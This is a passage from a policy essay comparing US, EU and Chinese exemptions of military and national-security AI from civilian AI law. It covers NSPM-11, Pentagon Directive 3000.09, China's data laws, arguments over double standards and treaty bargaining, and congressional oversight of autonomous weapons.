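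The sensitive civilian uses listed in M-24-10 also counted as high-impact, but only if the activity took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. That part of the framework did not protect foreigners abroad, though some of the other categories would still have applied. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, governed autonomous weapons.

Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write an assessment of the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. It was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, get an evaluation from someone not directly involved in developing it. The evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer.

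Agencies also had to look for unlawful discrimination, train operators, guard against overreliance on AI, give staff a protected way to report improper uses, and continue monitoring after deployment. If AI influenced the hiring, promotion or medical assessment of federal staff, agencies had further duties, such as telling employees when AI had informed a decision against them.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular application, but not the nine prohibitions. According to AGORA's copy of the framework, the officer first had to consult civil-liberties and privacy officials or other relevant staff. The officer then had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, seriously impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to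 report it to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

Outsiders would have learned from the published number that the Pentagon had, say, 40 active waivers, but not which systems the waivers covered or whether lives depended on those systems. The annual inventories of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser, not to the public.

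The framework also had more basic weaknesses as law. It gave nobody a right to sue, and a committee of deputies at the National Security Council could amend it without a new presidential order. Agencies had 180 days to begin following the risk practices, which put the deadline in April 2025, three months after Trump's second administration replaced the one that wrote the rules.

### NSPM-11

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the "national security enterprise": the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national-security role. Its policy has four pillars.

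The first, adoption, directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff "without delay". The Pentagon had already announced agreements the previous month with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

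Under the second pillar, adaptation, agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise one or develop their own. NSPM-11 also orders a plan for the computing power this would require, including new high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These provisions matter for leakage because, if a US-China agreement limited training at commercial laboratories but exempted government ones, American agencies would already have permission to develop AI themselves and a plan for the computers to run it on.

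The third pillar, assurance, requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Agencies must test what they adopt, and the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. These requirements partly address the risk of losing control of a military model, but the memorandum specifies no test result that would require an agency to stop using a system. Under the Biden framework, agencies were not to use high-impact AI that failed its tests.

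The same pillar contains the bar on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is not entirely clear whether the government could approve a supplier's ability to disable a system or only its ability to modify one. The fact sheet's wording is looser, barring companies from doing any of these things without prior approval.

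The military wants this bar because a commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might switch off in the middle of an operation. But the bar also removes a safeguard. A company that found a dangerous flaw in its model could withdraw it from civilian customers at once, but it would need the government's consent to make a major change to the version the military depends on. If an agreement relied on developers to shut down unsafe models, they would still need that consent for military versions.

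The last pillar, Accountability, forbids agencies from using or developing AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The surveillance clause adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The privacy language refers to "American citizens", whereas the Biden framework's ban on profiling people for exercising their rights protected "individuals".

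NSPM-11 enforces its policy mainly against suppliers. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They may terminate for default, which treats the company as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no proof of fault. The same rules apply to subcontracts. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) connects this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over contractual limits on military use of its models. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four pillars to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

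Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump's exceptions allow an agency to keep buying from a company it would otherwise have to drop, whereas Biden's waivers allowed an agency to skip a safety practice.

### Rescission before replacement

NSPM-11 "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" presumably includes it, because Biden's officials wrote the framework to carry out section 4.2 of NSM-25. Directive 3000.09 is older and remained in force while the Pentagon revised it, as NSPM-11 also required. It is less clear whether the rules that individual agencies had written under the framework still apply.

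The rescission took effect immediately. NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a replacement policy on the use of AI in these systems, with reporting requirements. It set the same deadline for a classified annex.

There seems to be no public report that the policy has appeared. This is only weak evidence that the officials missed the deadline, because NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy. The annex is even harder to trace, because its contents are secret and the memorandum does not require anyone to announce its completion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether American intelligence agencies currently have detailed AI rules comparable to the ones Trump rescinded. A Chinese negotiator who asked what rules now govern those agencies could get an answer only from the US government, and could not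 verify it.

Under NSPM-12, a committee drawn mostly from the security side writes the new policy. Its four members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, and the director of the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence and code-making agency. Each acts through a technology or security official, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, which deals mainly with cybersecurity. The attorney general may recommend an adviser, but no seat is reserved for a civil-liberties office.

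NSPM-11 does tell them to make the policy as consistent with M-25-21 as "appropriate". If they take that seriously, national-security AI could have precautions much like those for civilian agencies. But the word "appropriate" also lets them depart from M-25-21 wherever they choose.

The table compares the public rules on each side of 5 June 2026.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
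| Nuclear weapons | Ban on removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision | No mention |
| Civilian casualty estimates | Only with rigorous testing and trained supervision | No specific rule; general duty to test AI |
| Surveillance and speech | Ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights, and on unlawfully suppressing speech | Ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and on censoring free speech |
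| Discrimination and bias | Ban on unlawful discrimination; duty to look for it in high-impact systems | Ban on embedding "ideological bias" |
| Emotions and biometrics | Ban on most emotion detection and on inferring religion, politics and similar traits from biometrics alone | No specific rule |
| Immigration and asylum | No final decisions by AI | No specific rule |
| Intelligence reports written solely by AI | Warning to readers | No specific rule |
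| Precautions before risky uses | Written assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent review | General testing; details left to the new policy |
| Waivers | From safety practices, for up to a year | From contract termination, for up to a year |
| Public reporting | Yearly number of waivers | None specified; reporting left to the new policy |
| Suppliers' ability to disable a system | No comparable rule in the framework | Agencies must prevent it |

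Where the right-hand column is blank, other rules can still bar agencies from doing what the framework prohibited. The Constitution, anti-discrimination law and the law of war still apply, and other Pentagon policies may still require human control of nuclear weapons. The clearest losses are the rules that went beyond existing law, such as the warning on AI-written intelligence reports and the ban on most emotion detection.

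The nuclear prohibition matters most for diplomacy because it matched the promise Biden made to Xi a few weeks later. Since June 2026, the president's main directive on military AI has not included that prohibition, and China could reasonably ask which American document now implements the promise.

Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 tightened or loosened the rules. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as "lip service". Klare sees "a more cautious, custodial stance" with several restraints. They are probably comparing NSPM-11 with different things. Klare starts from Trump's first year back in office, when the administration set out to dismantle rules on AI, and a duty to test military systems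 looks cautious by comparison. But NSPM-11 has fewer specific prohibitions than the framework it replaced and much less detail about precautions. In its fact sheet, the White House justified the change by describing NSM-25 as outdated and saying it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

All of this happened without Congress. OMB's civilian guidance has been nearly as changeable as the security rules. The difference is that the public can read M-25-21, the civilian memo that replaced M-24-10.

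### A security agency reviews civilian models

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It followed the discovery that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was very good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could exploit. According to Klare, under the order the NSA decides when a model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model" and sets up a process for reviewing such models. Developers may then submit them to the government before public release, leaving time to repair any flaws. The order also calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry can jointly find and fix serious cyber vulnerabilities.

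Submission is voluntary, as testing was under NSM-25. That memorandum made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) the main contact for developers and assigned classified testing to other agencies. Under the new order, the NSA, a spy agency, decides which civilian models deserve attention. There is a practical case for this, because the NSA knows far more than the Commerce Department about how hostile governments break into computers.

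Oversight is still lopsided, because the NSA helps examine what private companies plan to sell to the public, while AI in the government's own national security systems follows rules that the NSA's director helps to write. A review before public release also has no obvious starting point for a model that will never be released. If an intelligence agency trained a model for its own analysts, neither the order, as Klare describes it, nor the AI Act would give anyone outside the agency a reason to look at it.

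The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also focuses on companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to adopt safety policies. They promised internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during model training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. Because the promises are the companies' own, they could cover a military model only through a company that signed, and would not cover one that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency trained itself.

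State laws have similar limits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to developers. Under constitutional doctrine, a state cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress allows it. California wrote part of this limit into its law by excluding the federal government's lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still comply when it develops its large models, but it may remove details from its published safety documents to protect national security.

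## The case that Western and Chinese exemptions are alike

The view that Europe, the United States and China leave the same gap rests on what their laws cover, not on any similarity between their political systems. All three regulate civilian AI, but their main rules do not cover military programs. The executive, or in China the Party's military leadership, decides how to control those programs and keeps many of the controls secret. A government's AI law therefore does not show that it restrains the programs its rivals fear.

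Civilian AI law is useless as evidence about armies because it does not cover them. If the AI Act does not apply to the French air force, a rival can learn nothing about what the air force does from French companies' compliance, even if it is perfect. A rival can rely on France's military rules only if it can read them, so France would have to disclose them to answer doubts. Even then, rules that one office can rewrite are poor evidence of how an army will behave in two years.

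Nobody seems to have published the full argument that Western and Chinese exemptions are alike. ECNL and Vogiatzoglou criticise the European exemption, the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticises the American rules, and other writers describe secrecy in Washington or in Beijing. Chinese officials and scholars accuse the West of double standards, but usually over other issues.

### What Chinese rules leave out

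Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* limits them to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. They do not cover research and development or a company's use of a model in its own business. They also need no military exemption, because a military language model that a PLA officer uses to draft orders, or a model that a company trains only for the PLA, is not a public service. This exclusion is wider than the European one, because it also covers a Chinese bank's internal model.

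As with the American rules, coverage depends on how a model is used. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. DeepSeek must follow the measures when it offers the public a chatbot, but a battle simulation is not a public service. Chinese regulators worry a great deal about what the public reads. Rules from 2022, for example, require companies to register algorithms with "public opinion characteristics" or "social mobilization capabilities". Checking a model for forbidden political content does not test whether it can distinguish a tank from a civilian vehicle, so the civilian checks probably give little assurance about military use.

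China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers nearly all data handling in mainland China, including the data used to train AI systems, though it is not an AI law. Article 54 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission. English translations differ on how much freedom this gives the Commission. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the Commission writes its measures "according to provisions separate from this Law". In the translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, it writes them separately but "in accordance with this Law", which is closer to the Chinese wording (依据本法另行制定).

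On the second reading, the law's general principles should guide the Commission. These include Article 28, which requires new data technologies to conform to social morals and ethics. The choice of reading may matter little in practice, because the law gives no civilian body the power to reject what the Commission writes.

The Cybersecurity Law divides regulatory authority in the same way. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI that commits the state to support research and computing power, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. But under Article 79, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the Commission "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks". This clause and Article 54 concern protecting networks and data, and neither mentions AI in weapons or command. They are good evidence of how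 Chinese legislators divide authority, but only indirect evidence of how the PLA governs its AI.

The Data Security Law does apply to the police and the civilian intelligence service. Article 6 makes them regulators of data security, and Article 35 requires them to go through "strict approval procedures" before they obtain data for national security or criminal investigations. On paper, this leaves a narrower gap than the AI Act, which does not apply to national-security uses at all. However, Article 35 does not specify which official must give approval. It also requires companies to cooperate, and those that refuse face a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). Other rules determine the punishment for officials who break the law.

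### The three arrangements compared

The European column below mostly describes the member states, since the EU has no army of its own.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | Anyone using an AI system exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Agencies and contractors running national security systems | Under the generative-AI measures, anyone not serving the public; under the data and cybersecurity laws, the military |
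| Who writes the substitute rules | National parliaments, governments and defence ministries | The president, a committee of security officials and the Pentagon | The Central Military Commission for the PLA; the legislature and ministries for the police and intelligence services |
| Are they public? | Some statutes are, such as the Dutch intelligence act; internal rules often are not | NSPM-11 and Directive 3000.09 are; NSPM-11's annex is classified, and its detailed policy has not appeared | General principles are; no PLA rulebook on AI is known |
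| Who can change them | The same national bodies | The president, without Congress; the Pentagon for its own directives | The Commission, which Xi chairs |
| Who can enforce them | National authorities and courts | Agency heads and the White House; courts where another law applies | The PLA's own commanders, discipline inspectors and courts |

The three are most alike in what they exempt. Europe differs from the other two in who writes the rules, because a parliament passed the Dutch act and only a parliament can repeal it. In the United States and China, one leader can change the rules. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on his own authority, and Xi makes military regulations in much the same way. In January 2026 Xi signed an order issuing regulations on military theory, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026). Few colleagues remain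 who could object, since purges had cut the Commission from seven members to Xi and one general, as AFP's *China issues new rules to keep senior military officials in check* (2026) reported. An American president still has to work within the statutes that Congress passes, but few of those deal with military AI.

Secrecy is a problem in both countries. The law professor Ashley Deeks calls the American version a "double black box" because classification hides what agencies do with AI, and the complexity of the algorithms hides why a system produced a given answer. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she warns that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, though she does not accuse officials of bad faith. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book, notes that national-security agencies do most of their work in classified settings. Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in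 March 2026 that AI would make unlawful secret activity even harder to identify. She is concerned with what Americans can find out about their own government, and a Chinese analyst starts with less information about it than they do.

American analysts face the same difficulty with China. According to *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025), no outsider can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The PLA's best-known public assurance comes from the newspaper PLA Daily, which has said for years that machines may sort sensor data and draft options but cannot replace commanders. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the military can keep this promise.

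China is more secretive than the United States about its rules for military AI, though. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Britain and India have since published similar ones. China "has not yet formalized" any, according to Mishra and colleagues. In the same month as their report, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control in which it acknowledged the need for a quality control system, a risk response mechanism and ethics education in military AI, but set no rules. Chinese analysts can read Directive 3000.09 and notice when the Pentagon changes it, while American analysts have no comparable PLA text. Those who consider the exemptions alike can rightly reply that reading a directive does not show whether anyone obeys it, but a published rule at least gives outsiders something to measure conduct against.

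### The charge of double standards

The Chinese government makes this complaint officially in a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), where it says it opposes "political coercion, exceptionalism, and double standards" in arms control. Its main example is the plan by the United States and Britain to supply Australia with submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium. On newer technologies, including AI, it objects to rules made by "certain country blocs" and wants the United Nations to take the central role. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua University report on the global governance of AI security, similarly accuse the United States and Europe of using "soft rules" to build up their advantage.

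China's defence ministry was blunter in March 2026, after the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of AI companies' models and blacklisted Anthropic for refusing. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reported that the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, condemned "the unrestricted application of AI by the military" and said it could bring about the future shown in *The Terminator*. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that he also said humans must control all relevant weapon systems, but he did not cite any Chinese rule that requires this.

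These critics object to American conduct, or to Western governments writing rules among themselves. None of them argues that, because Western AI laws exempt Western armies, the West has no standing to ask about the PLA. One possible reason is that the argument would invite questions about Chinese law. Beijing's call for "universal participation" does not amount to this argument either, because it means that every country should take part in making the rules, and an agreement that included every country could still exempt every army. *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that Shen repeated the call at the United Nations in June 2026.

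Americans make a similar accusation against China. A week before Jiang spoke, a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to companies about AI tools that could search China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter, whose question appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking who called this a response to China's "lack of guardrails". The ministry's spokeswoman replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of American policy, but it shows how each side can use the other's lack of limits to excuse its own lack of them.

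### The argument from standing

People might draw the moral conclusion that a state may not demand from others what it does not do itself. Philosophers discuss a similar idea as the standing to blame. A habitual liar who accuses a colleague of lying may be right, but the colleague can fairly ask why he of all people is complaining. By the same reasoning, Washington could not ask Beijing to bind the PLA by law while the Pentagon's AI rules depend on the president, and neither could France, which fought to keep the exemption in the AI Act.

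This argument works against one kind of demand, that China accept limits on military work from which the United States exempts itself. If the United States proposed a cap on training compute that covered Chinese companies working for the PLA but not American companies working for the Pentagon, China could fairly call that a double standard, and governments elsewhere would probably agree. The white paper appeals to developing countries in particular, so a proposal that looked hypocritical could lose the United States support there even if China's record were no better.

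This argument fails against an offer of mutual restraint. If the United States proposed that both countries put their militaries under the same cap, it would be asking China to do only what it was willing to do itself. Treaties exist largely to make states do things they are not yet doing. If only states that already restrained themselves could propose restraint, most arms control would not have happened, because the countries that negotiated limits on nuclear weapons were the ones building them.

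Lack of standing also does not make a demand wrong. During the Anthropic dispute, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University said that current language models are not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons, according to the university's *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*. If he is right, the PLA should not use them that way either, and an American general could truthfully say so whatever the Pentagon was doing. Requiring standing would also rule out Jiang Bin's complaint about unrestricted military AI, because the Chinese government has published no restrictions of its own. Neither government could then raise the danger, even though it would remain.

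### The argument from bargaining

The other, practical conclusion is that a government will not give up military freedom unless it gets something worth at least as much in return. This holds even if no one is a hypocrite and the exemptions are not morally equivalent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would lose 4 units of security by restraining the PLA and gain 10 if the American military were restrained. If both countries comply, China gains 6 overall. If the agreement covers the PLA but exempts the Pentagon, China loses 4 and gains nothing, so it refuses. If the agreement covers both but Chinese officials see only a 30 per cent chance that the Pentagon will comply, they expect to gain 3 and lose 4, so they refuse again. In general, China accepts only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance that the United States complies, *b* is what China gains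 from that compliance and *c* is what it loses by complying itself. In this example, *p* has to exceed 40 per cent. The same condition applies to the United States.

Secrecy and changeable rules lower *p*. If the Pentagon had strict AI rules and always obeyed them, the argument from standing would fail, since the United States would be doing what it asked of China. But Chinese officials could not see inside the classified programs, and they would remember that Trump rescinded NSM-25 in a day. They would still have reason to reject a treaty that bound the PLA and left the Pentagon to its own rules.

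China might also want more than equal treatment. China's State Council Information Office holds in a white paper that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and must make deep cuts before others join the negotiations. The white paper does not extend this to AI. But if Beijing believed the American military was well ahead in AI, it could argue that the United States should stop first.

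What China gets in return does not have to be military, which limits the argument. The white paper also calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Beijing might accept a lopsided limit on the PLA in exchange for chips, though Washington would be reluctant to sell hardware that would make the limit easier to break.

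A general who fears losing control of his own system has reason to keep a human in charge whatever the enemy does. For such limits *c* is small or even negative, which may help explain why Biden and Xi could agree on human control of nuclear weapons without settling anything else about military AI. A ceiling on training compute is different, because each military would give up capability that the other might secretly keep. China would have almost no reason to accept a ceiling that bound the PLA but exempted the Pentagon, even if every American program were well run.

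## The case that democratic oversight makes the Western exemptions different

Military and intelligence agencies that are exempt from AI law must still obey other laws. Human-rights law covers surveillance by French intelligence officers, and American commanders who use AI to choose targets must follow the law of armed conflict. Legislators in both countries vote on these agencies' budgets and can hold inquiries, inspectors and journalists can expose abuses, and software companies can refuse to take part. People who consider the Western exemptions different from China's argue that these checks provide much of the restraint that an AI law would, and that the PLA faces almost none of them from outside the Party.

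The US government also claims that its rivals use military AI with little regard for human oversight. Outsiders can hardly test this, because they cannot see whether PLA officers live up to the assurances in PLA Daily. Senior US officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). American restraint would then depend partly on what US officials believe China is doing.

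### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09 sets out how Pentagon staff should design, test and approve weapons that choose their own targets. American policy does not ban these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although news reports often say it does.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose an army launches a drone against tanks. If an operator has picked out a particular column, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself there. If the operator has told it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a type of tank as a specific group of targets.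 Adding a button to call off the attack would make it an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can change with the weapon, the type of war and even the different functions of one weapon. A commander can satisfy the requirement by deciding when, where and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so nobody has to control it by hand.

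Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A human in the loop usually means a person who selects each target or group of targets, and the directive plainly permits weapons that work without one. A Chinese analyst who compared the official's statement with the directive would learn to discount such assurances.

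An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They have to confirm that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop attacking or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot. They also check its safeguards against failure, its test plans or results, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon needs a new review if developers later change its algorithms or intended targets beyond what the officials approved.

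All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones, as long as they fire only at equipment such as incoming missiles. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review for any other weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The directive's separate duties to design for human judgment and to check the weapon's legality would still apply.

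The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. The second exclusion probably covers a language model that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets. This is a large gap, because armies already use such models in wartime. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran.

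Congress has made it harder to change the directive quietly. By law, the secretary of defence must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The defence act for 2026 added a requirement that Congress be notified of waivers. None of these laws requires congressional approval for a change or waiver.

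### The revision and the new targeting doctrine

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The order's stated aim, as Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes it, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had received no answer.

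There seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the new version, so outsiders can't say what it changes. The lack of a report is probably more informative here than it is for NSPM-11's classified annex, because the Pentagon published the 2023 text and announced it in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, which presented the update as a sign of its commitment to transparency. But the Pentagon could also have finished the revision and told only the congressional committees.

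In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need only an update. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a good reason to expect tests for malfunctions, since no commander wants a drone that attacks his own troops, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that works as intended and starts a wider war.

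The Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs, had already changed the doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require the armed forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

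These passages come from a chapter on the future and do not authorise any weapon, which would still have to go through the directive's review. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but supplies none. The document is unclassified, but the newest public version dates from 2018. The press did act as a check, but two months late and only because a reporter obtained a copy.

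### Legal reviews and auditors

The law of armed conflict is the weakest reason to treat the Western exemptions as different, because China is also a party to the Geneva Conventions. Any difference has to come from the people who apply the law. In the United States, these include military lawyers, who review the legality of a new weapon before the Pentagon buys it.

A secretary can put those lawyers under pressure without changing the directive. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth said they should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a commander's request to use such a system must sign an explanation, which goes to a task force responsible for getting the equipment into use. Haste is less dangerous with counter-drone weapons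 than with others because they mostly shoot at machines. If the same approach were applied to weapons that attack people, it would be much harder for a lawyer to refuse.

Investigations after an attack are another check. Early in the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in the city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. According to reports, the cause was outdated data that labelled the school as a military site. Public accounts do not establish that AI caused the mistake. Such an inquiry may prevent similar strikes, but it depends on the Pentagon investigating itself.

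Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a review of the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings. The GAO questioned ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. It compared their answers with six principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, which call for measures such as testing and real-time monitoring. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match them. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

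Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The finding about staff is harder to excuse. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had permission to hire ten people, but in February 2026 it had filled only three posts and had little prospect of filling the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, one of which was to fix the understaffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October, and the GAO can't compel it to. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

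Nobody could learn this much about a PLA program from a public audit. But the audit also shows that a published rule can go partly unfollowed for years, which supports the view that written policies deserve little trust.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, have less protection than the GAO. A president can remove them, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The Pentagon's independent testing office is also vulnerable. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

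### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress could turn parts of the directive into a statute, which no secretary could rewrite. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, finished on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that the text is largely based on a bill by two senior Democrats and that the Republican majority accepted it.

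The draft would write the senior review into law. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a prohibition that disappeared from presidential policy when NSPM-11 replaced Biden's framework. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft does not include that ban. It would also forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States, according to NOTUS.

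The Senate bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. The House committee's version requires less, telling the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues. As of October, Congress had not settled the final act, and it is uncertain how much of the Senate text it will keep.

Meanwhile Hegseth has begun reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. A memo of 30 November set the timetable, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The planning team, called Project Agincourt, must consult Congress by 31 December about special powers to buy equipment. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January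 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October.

Accounts differ on whether Congress could prevent this. Vincent writes that a new command of this type needs a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and has 60 days to notify Congress. The second account is more convincing because it cites the law and a precedent. Congress would keep some influence, since the Senate must confirm the commander and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. But the memo says that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

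The Senate's draft would also authorise a similar command, so the two branches mostly agree on the goal. The new command would have to follow the current directive like any other command. But its purpose is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap crewless weapons quickly, so its leaders will have reason to see reviews as an obstacle.

### The Anthropic dispute

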